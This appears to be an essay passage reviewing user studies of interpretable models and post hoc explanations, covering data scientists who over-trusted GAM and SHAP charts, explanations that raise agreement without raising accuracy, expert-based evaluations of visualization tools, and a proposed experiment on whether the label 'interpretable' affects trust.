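Readable models may still help people find mistakes, despite the results of these experiments. The experimenters invented the three-bathroom apartment after noticing in the formula how much each bathroom added. They were looking for a weakness, as an auditor would, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments also covered only one kind of model and one subject, and a loan officer with years of experience may notice more than a layperson.

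### Data scientists who believed the charts

Experts can also trust too easily. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and then planted such problems in a dataset of people's incomes. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data. A model trained on these data predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

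They then watched 11 other data scientists examine a model. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and which Kaur and colleagues class as inherently interpretable. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complex model with almost the same accuracy. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike at 38. One who noticed the spike said they were "not sure why" it was there but accepted it because the explanation showed it. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

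In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, those who used the GAM answered questions about their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This result favours readable models, though the comparison varied the model as well as the kind of chart.

About half the respondents saw scrambled charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Few people in any group voiced suspicions, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness highly.

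Most of them had also misunderstood what they were looking at. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction. Some participants in the observed sessions trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. A tool's popularity would not change if the model it explained got worse, so by Jacovi and colleagues' test this trust was unwarranted.

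People with more machine-learning experience tended to be less willing to use the model, but one respondent with four years' experience saw scrambled charts and reported no "red flags".

### Explanations that persuade

Earlier studies seemed to show that explanations help people and AI systems make decisions together. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out a flaw in these studies. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the system is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their results, even an explanation with no useful information. The test should be whether the person and the system together do better than either alone.

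Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. Each participant judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The system was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Of the 1,626 people recruited, about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy.

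One group saw the system's answer and its confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, either LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the system or an expert chose a phrase. For the logic questions, an expert wrote a short argument.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the system alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME's highlights for the chosen answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

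The totals hid two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's case. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see and people learned to rely on it less.

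Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent blind agreement by having the system also show reasons for its second-best answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

People still liked the explanations. The table gives the share who found the system's help useful. Experts wrote the explanations in the last column, which also included the case for a second answer when confidence was low.

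| Task | Confidence only | Confidence and expert explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| Logic questions | 45% | 63% |

These explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did. A company that chose explanations by asking users which they preferred could easily end up paying for ones that users rate more highly but that lead to the same decisions.

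Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with the model more often, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a clear formula did not make people follow ordinary predictions more closely. This may be because highlighted words give people reasons to accept a particular answer, whereas a formula only shows how the model calculates. The tasks also differed, so settling this would require a direct comparison.

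The comparison most relevant to the distinction between interpretability and explainability is between a readable model and a black box with post hoc explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a readable model with an unexplained black box, and Bansal and colleagues compared explained answers with unexplained ones. Kaur and colleagues included both a readable model and post hoc explanations, but they asked people to assess a model, not to decide cases with its help. None of the three studies shows whether a loan officer would rely more sensibly on the scorecard or on the black box with an attribution.

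None of these studies used explanations written by a language model, which can be more fluent than highlighted words. Ai and colleagues tested such explanations in 2025 and found no significant overall improvement in how well people located faults. The earlier studies also found no general benefit, but this result concerns people's skill at a task, not their reliance on a model's advice.

### Evidence from a few experts

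Visualization researchers often support a tool by reporting that experts found it useful. Subramonyam and Hullman's *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) examined 52 papers about visual tools for building and improving machine-learning models. The early studies that shaped the tools involved 2 to 20 people, and in three papers the authors served as the experts. Researchers often relied on the same small group to design a tool and to evaluate it.

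An expert who has met regularly with a tool's designers for a year knows what each chart should show, and may trust the tool partly because she trusts the designers. A new user lacks both that knowledge and that relationship. Many of the papers also used familiar practice data, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, where an expert already knows what kinds of mistakes to expect.

The papers often relied on the experts' approval instead of evidence that the tool had worked. In 27 of the 52 papers, someone acted on what the tool revealed, for example by correcting the training data. An expert took at least one such action in 15 of these papers, and in the other 12 the authors acted in their own examples. Only 19 papers described or measured the effect on the model or its development.

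Subramonyam and Hullman left out papers that focused on trust or fairness, so their figures can't show how often tools create false trust. The figures do show that an expert's praise may establish little. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists also felt that they understood their charts, but planted faults revealed that they often did not. Still, the papers Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed had attempted an evaluation, unlike about a third of the visualization techniques in Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' collection.

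### Trust between people

A loan officer may trust a model because a colleague recommended it. In their manifesto *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Fostering Trust in AI* (2021), Beauxis-Aussalet, Behrisch and colleagues argue that trust is not a technical problem, because it also depends on people's fears, experience and social surroundings. They warn that a visualization that explains only part of a model may create unjustified trust. They also ask whether people can trust a system at all, or only its makers.

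They add that trust changes over time. Residents may take tornado warnings less seriously after false alarms, even if the forecasters had said a tornado was unlikely. A loan officer could react the same way to a few conspicuous mistakes by a model that is usually right. Bansal and colleagues' tasks lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to show how her trust would develop over a year.

The manifesto offers arguments and examples and doesn't test its claims, but it identifies causes of trust that no change to the model or its charts would remove. Trust with these causes can still be warranted. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, people can gain extrinsic trust from an expert's opinion. The colleague's recommendation connects the loan officer's trust to the model's quality if he has checked the model and would have advised against a bad one, but not if he recommends whatever the lender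 buys.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and transport. The paper distinguishes people who build models, people who look for faults in them and people who use them. At the lender, these might be a developer, a credit specialist and the loan officer.

The practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed described interpretability as something the people involved negotiate while they plan, build and use a model. For example, a developer might propose a scorecard index made from forty account statistics. If the credit specialist objects that no loan officer could explain it to an applicant, they might agree on "high debt" instead. That conversation helps make the scorecard readable, and it may also lead the specialist to trust the developer more. The interviewees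 said that building trust within the organization mattered as much as building trust in the model.

Seventeen of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the researchers found them through acquaintances and recommendations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how builders see the negotiation than of how users see it, and users such as loan officers might say that nobody consulted them.

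On this view, a lender might benefit from a readable model because a developer, a specialist and a loan officer can all discuss a scorecard line by line. They could also discuss an attribution for the black box, but they might agree on a description of the model that is wrong. Neither the apartment experiments nor Bansal and colleagues' tasks could have detected this plausible advantage of readable models, because each participant worked alone.

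### Would the word alone matter?

A supplier can call a product "interpretable" or "explainable" without changing it. None of the experiments described here varied only that word. Kaur and colleagues called both the GAM and SHAP "interpretability tools", so the word can't account for the differences they found between the two tools.

The closest test is in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment. About 200 people saw the eight-feature black box labelled "Model", and about 200 others saw the same predictions labelled "Human Expert". The label made no significant difference to how closely people followed the predictions. In earlier work by Logg, people who knew nothing about the predictions' quality followed them more when they seemed to come from an algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think their own participants ignored the label because they had seen how good the predictions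 were.

If that is right, the word "interpretable" should matter most to people with no experience of the model, such as an applicant who reads the word in a letter or a manager comparing two suppliers' brochures. A loan officer who has used the model for a hundred cases can judge it by its record.

An experiment could test this with the lender's two models, because they make the same decisions. One group of participants would see the scorecard, another the black box alone, and a third the black box with an attribution. Within each group, the experimenters would randomly assign each participant a description of the system as "interpretable", "explainable" or simply "a model". Everyone would judge the same applications, and the system would be right about most of them and wrong about some. Half the participants would see the system's past record first.

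The experimenters would record how much people say they trust the system, and how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Comparing results across the three words would show how the label affects these measures, and comparing the scorecard with the attribution would provide the direct test that the earlier studies lack.

The experiment would need about 300 people for each word to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, the difference in stated confidence in the first apartment experiment. It would need more than 3,000 for each word if the effect were only 0.07, as in the second apartment experiment.

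Researchers could then apply Jacovi and colleagues' test by replacing the system with a much worse one for some participants. If people who had read "interpretable" kept trusting the worse system while the others stopped, the word itself would be producing unwarranted trust.
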